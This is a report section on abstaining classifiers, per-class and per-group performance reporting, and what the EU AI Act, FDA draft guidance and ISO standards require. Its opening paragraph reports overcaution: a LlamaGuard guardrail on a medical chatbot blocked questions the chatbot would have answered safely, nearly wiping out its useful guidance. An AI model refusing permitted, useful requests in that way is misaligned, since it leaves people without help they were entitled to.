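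A guardrail's usual fallback is to refuse, but refusing can also withhold useful answers. In the medical study, adding LlamaGuard 3 (1B) to a chatbot cut its rate of unsafe answers from 1.6% to 0.1%. But the score for giving safe and useful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100, because the guardrail blocked questions that the chatbot would have answered with safe advice. A fallback that offered general safety information or a way to reach a doctor might have kept some of the benefit of that advice.

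Improving the weak groups first makes abstaining more useful. When Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the loss on the worst group, accuracy across groups became similar, and abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. This training needs group labels, which developers often lack. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends breaking down results by sensitive attributes and documenting what happens to the cases on which a model abstains. It also warns that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it doesn't want to serve. For each critical class, the report should give the share of wrong answers, the share of abstentions and the fallback's results on the abstained cases.

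### What laws and standards ask for

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires more detail about performance on groups of people than on classes. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and requires their instructions to state the accuracy and the metrics used. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include, when appropriate, the system's "performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" on whom it is meant to be used. The technical documentation listed in Annex IV must include "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" and "the overall expected level of accuracy".

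None of these passages expressly requires providers to report recall for every class, so a provider could report overall accuracy, break it down by age and sex, and still not show that the system misses half of all melanomas. Other provisions make that harder to defend. Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, and overall accuracy is a poor metric for a system meant to find cancer. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks to health and safety, which could well include a known weak class. Patients with melanoma are also arguably a group of persons, but the text doesn't settle whether it covers groups defined by what the system is trying to predict.

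These duties don't apply in all three domains. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to the law on vehicle approval, and a chatbot's guardrail isn't automatically high-risk. Medical software can be high-risk if the medical device rules require an outside body to assess it. As adopted, the Act applied the high-risk duties to listed uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so providers should check the current consolidated text.

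The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, which is not binding, recommends reporting performance and its uncertainty for relevant subgroups of patients. For a device that answers yes or no, medical studies usually report sensitivity and specificity, which are the recalls of the two classes. A device that chooses among many diagnoses needs both measures reported for each diagnosis, and subgroup results by age or sex don't replace them.

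Two technical standards address per-class performance more directly. ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, covers how to measure and report the performance of machine-learning classifiers, including with confusion matrices, precision and recall. It helps testers produce comparable figures but doesn't specify what recall is high enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI from the hazards of the whole vehicle, then support them with evidence. It sets no universal minimum recall for pedestrians or cyclists, so developers still have to work one out and justify it.
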